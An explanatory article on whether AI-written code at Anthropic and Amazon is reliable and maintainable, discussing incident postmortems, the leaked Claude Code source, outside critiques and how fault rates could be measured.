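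Anthropic then ran Code Review on the pull requests responsible. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the other relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not find it. This suggests that a better model with more context would help, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the faulty change. The company also knew which pull requests to test and did not say how many other problems the review reported.

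Anthropic did not publish the size of the pull requests, but it described the design as simple, so they may have been small. The case is therefore weak evidence against large changes. It is still good evidence against judging code by the diff alone, because the bug arose where three parts of the system met: Claude Code's handling of the conversation, Anthropic's API and the model's reasoning. A 2,500-line change may touch more of these places, and a reviewer would have less time for each.

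Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a few lines to the system prompt telling it to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the release, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The fault was in the testing before release, which missed the drop. This is an example of the danger Shihipar described, that one badly chosen sentence affects every user.

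### What did Anthropic change afterwards?

Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact version of Claude Code that customers use. Staff had been using a version for testing new features, so their experience was a poorer check on the public version. The company also began letting Code Review read additional repositories.

Every change to the system prompt now has to go through a broad set of tests for each model. For any change that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic promised a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. It also built tools to make prompt changes easier for people to review. None of these measures limits the size of a pull request or requires another human approval, which makes sense given what caused the faults.

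A setting also caused a smaller incident, which Anthropic described in June. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of model-training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. Anthropic said this would normally take two to three days. The company did not say who had written the upgrade. Faster diagnosis limits the damage from such faults but doesn't stop them getting through.

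### What happened at Amazon?

Amazon also encourages its engineers to use AI coding tools, and in March 2026 its shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, it lost 6.3 million orders.

The role of AI is in dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times, which saw two versions of an internal document. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the document.

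Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. NDTV links the 2 March outage to Q, Amazon's coding assistant. It attributes the far larger 5 March outage to a change that went live without the company's formal documentation and approval process.

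The earlier outage shows that AI can cause trouble through its advice as well as its code. The later one was a failure of the release process, and only a strict approval rule that engineers could not bypass would have prevented it. As described, neither outage happened because reviewers missed a bug in a large AI-written change.

The Financial Times had also linked an AI coding tool called Kiro to a disruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. Amazon responded, according to GeekWire, that the disruption affected one service in one region. It blamed misconfigured access permissions, which it said could cause the same problem with any tool or with none.

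Amazon tightened its rules all the same. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the systems behind the shopping site, announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers working on them had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool, and pass automatic checks based on the company's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised more lasting safeguards, some using AI agents and others fixed rules.

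Press reports also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that no such rule existed and that it had not added any approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. This is consistent with the reset if the two-reviewer rule covered every change to the critical systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

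Over the same few months, Anthropic's Claude Code team was working towards less human review. The two policies differ less than they seem, because Amazon's reset covered its most important systems, and Anthropic's code owners still read critical changes. But Amazon wanted two reviewers for changes to those Amazon systems, and Anthropic has not described a similar rule.

### How good does Anthropic think Claude's code is?

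Code that works can still be hard to change later. In its June article, Anthropic judged Claude's code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand and build on it.

Anthropic considered the evidence clear that the code works. For a year, its staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, counting only those in which Claude Code clearly did what the user asked without needing correction.

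Under this measure, a session can count as a success even if its code contains a bug that surfaces a month later. The success rate could also rise partly because engineers are reading less of the code and so finding less to correct. Cuadron and Gupta found that Claude accepted most of the faulty code in their tests, which is another reason for caution, although a judge that can read the engineer's reactions has an easier task.

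In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The drop in errors is more concrete evidence than opinions of the code, but it covers only one class of error.

Anthropic reported only opinions on whether others can build on the code. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. Anthropic expected it to be better than human code within a year. The article says that staff did not fully agree, but a highlighted line elsewhere on the page states the same judgement as fact.

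Anthropic did not say how many people it asked or how they made the comparison. Those people may have remembered old human code as better than it was, or compared Claude's latest work with the code people still wrote by hand, which was probably unusual code by then. A fairer test would show engineers pairs of changes for similar tasks without saying who wrote them. It would be better still to have the engineers extend each change, and to measure how long that took and how many bugs they introduced.

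### What did outside engineers find in the leaked code?

The leak let outsiders see the source of a program that Claude had largely written. Stetskov's main example is a single function of 3,167 lines, longer than the largest pull requests Krieger described. It has 486 branch points, where the program chooses between paths, and the choices are nested up to 12 levels deep. One commenter thought the team should have split it into eight to ten modules.

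A function like that is hard to read and to test. Ten independent yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations, so no set of tests could cover every combination of 486. A small edit near the top could change what happens thousands of lines below, and a reviewer looking at the diff wouldn't see the effect.

Stetskov also points to a comment in the code about compaction, which shortens long conversations to fit the model's context window. In 1,279 sessions, compaction had failed at least 50 times in a row, and the repeated attempts wasted about 250,000 requests a day. Stetskov says that three lines of code limiting failed attempts would solve the problem, and accuses the team of releasing the program with a known bug. But the comment may explain a fix, as such comments often do, and the article does not show the code around it.

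Many critics also mocked the list of swear words that Claude Code used to detect frustrated users. They found it absurd that an AI company would match words instead of using its own model. Stetskov concedes that matching words is faster and cheaper. It is probably the sensible choice for a rough count of annoyed users.

In *The Cult Of Vibe Coding Is Insane*, Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, criticises the code for having many features twice, once as an agent and once as a tool. With such duplication, an engineer may fix a bug in one version and leave it in the other. Cohen thinks the team chose bad code by refusing to look at it. He does not blame AI, since Claude could merge the duplicates quickly once a person had explained which version to keep.

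Cohen and Stetskov probably underestimated how much the team reviewed its code. Stetskov quotes an anonymous commenter's claim that the team saw no point in reviewing AI-generated code. But Cherny had described human review of every change a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic's postmortem mentions several human reviews of the pull requests behind the deletion bug. Reviewers may have seen the 3,167-line function grow without stopping it, which can easily happen when each pull request adds only a few dozen lines.

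### Does messy code matter if the product succeeds?

In *The Claude Code Leak*, Fabisevich (2026) agrees that the code is "kind of garbage" but draws the opposite lesson. Claude Code was earning money at an annual rate of $2.5 billion, and its users were programmers, who are unusually fussy about software. Fabisevich argues that code should be judged by what it does, so a company should invest in systems that detect when a change hurts users and automatically repair or remove it.

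Commenters made similar points in *The cult of vibe coding is dogfooding run amok* (drob518, 2026), an online discussion of Cohen's post. One thought the leak proved that a team could break the traditional rules of good code and still build a hugely popular product. Another, who had worked at large companies and startups, called much of their code shocking.

These replies show that nobody, including the critics, had compared Claude Code with a hand-written program of similar size and age. The leaked files also did not show which parts Claude had written or with which model. The code was a snapshot from March, before the point when many Anthropic employees thought Claude had caught up.

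Popularity is a poor measure of maintainability, though, because customers can't see how much longer each new feature takes to build, and a fast-growing company can tolerate some wasted effort. Fabisevich's case for monitoring is also strongest when a failure is obvious, such as users being unable to log in. The April postmortem describes a less obvious failure, where Claude became forgetful. Users noticed it before Anthropic could reproduce it, and the bug stayed in the product for 15 days.

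### Can anyone measure maintainability?

Tools such as SonarQube can measure part of code quality. SonarQube detects "code smells", patterns that cause no immediate failure but make code confusing and hard to maintain. It also estimates how long an engineer would need to fix them, and this total is the technical debt. Dividing the technical debt by the estimated time to write the code gives the debt ratio. If the fixes would take 20 hours and writing the code would take 400, the ratio is 5%.

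Such a tool would probably flag the 3,167-line function. It might miss Cohen's duplicated features if the two versions used different code, and it would not detect that a program deletes Claude's reasoning too often. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) calls this kind of analysis a first step that can't replace testing and manual review. It also cites research showing that programs with more reported issues usually have more real problems.

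Much of the wider debate rests on weaker evidence. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of writing on AI and technical debt, draws on trade articles and online discussions as well as research. Titles in its reference list range from warnings of a "technical debt nightmare" to promises that AI will reduce debt, and several of the articles come from companies that sell software tools.

METR's study and the FrontierCode benchmark are more useful, since both rely on the standards of experienced maintainers. But in both, changes were judged one at a time, while poor structure does most of its harm over many changes. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment comes closer to measuring that harm because it used chains of linked requests, but its tests checked whether the code worked, not how easily someone else could change it.

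### How many changes contain a fault?

A list of incidents can't show whether Anthropic's code became more or less reliable as Claude took over writing it, because the answer also depends on how many changes engineers merged. If *N* is the number of merged changes and *r* is the share that bring a fault to users, the number of faulty changes is *N* × *r*.

Wang's figures for Anthropic's main repository, used in the table, show how much *N* can matter. The fault rates are hypothetical.

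| Case | Changes per day | Faulty changes per 1,000 | Faulty changes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 2,500 | 4 | 10 |
| September, same fault rate | 30,000 | 4 | 120 |
| September, half the fault rate | 30,000 | 2 | 60 |
| September, same number of faults | 30,000 | 0.33 | 10 |

If the fault rate per change halved, users would still run into six times as many faults because there would be so many more changes. Anthropic could then be right that its code had improved, even as customers found the product less reliable.

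Anthropic has not published *r* for any period, before or after Claude wrote most of the code. Its test on past incidents doesn't give the total number of bugs or changes. Stetskov counts eight service outages in one month, but gives no causes or earlier month for comparison, so *r* can't be calculated from that count either.

A useful series of fault rates would start in 2024, before Claude Code existed, and separate minor faults from serious ones. It would need to report faults per 1,000 lines as well as per change, because splitting one large pull request into ten small ones lowers the rate per change without improving the code. It would also need to count each change's faults over the same length of time in use, perhaps 90 days. Otherwise the newest code would look safest because its bugs had less time to appear.
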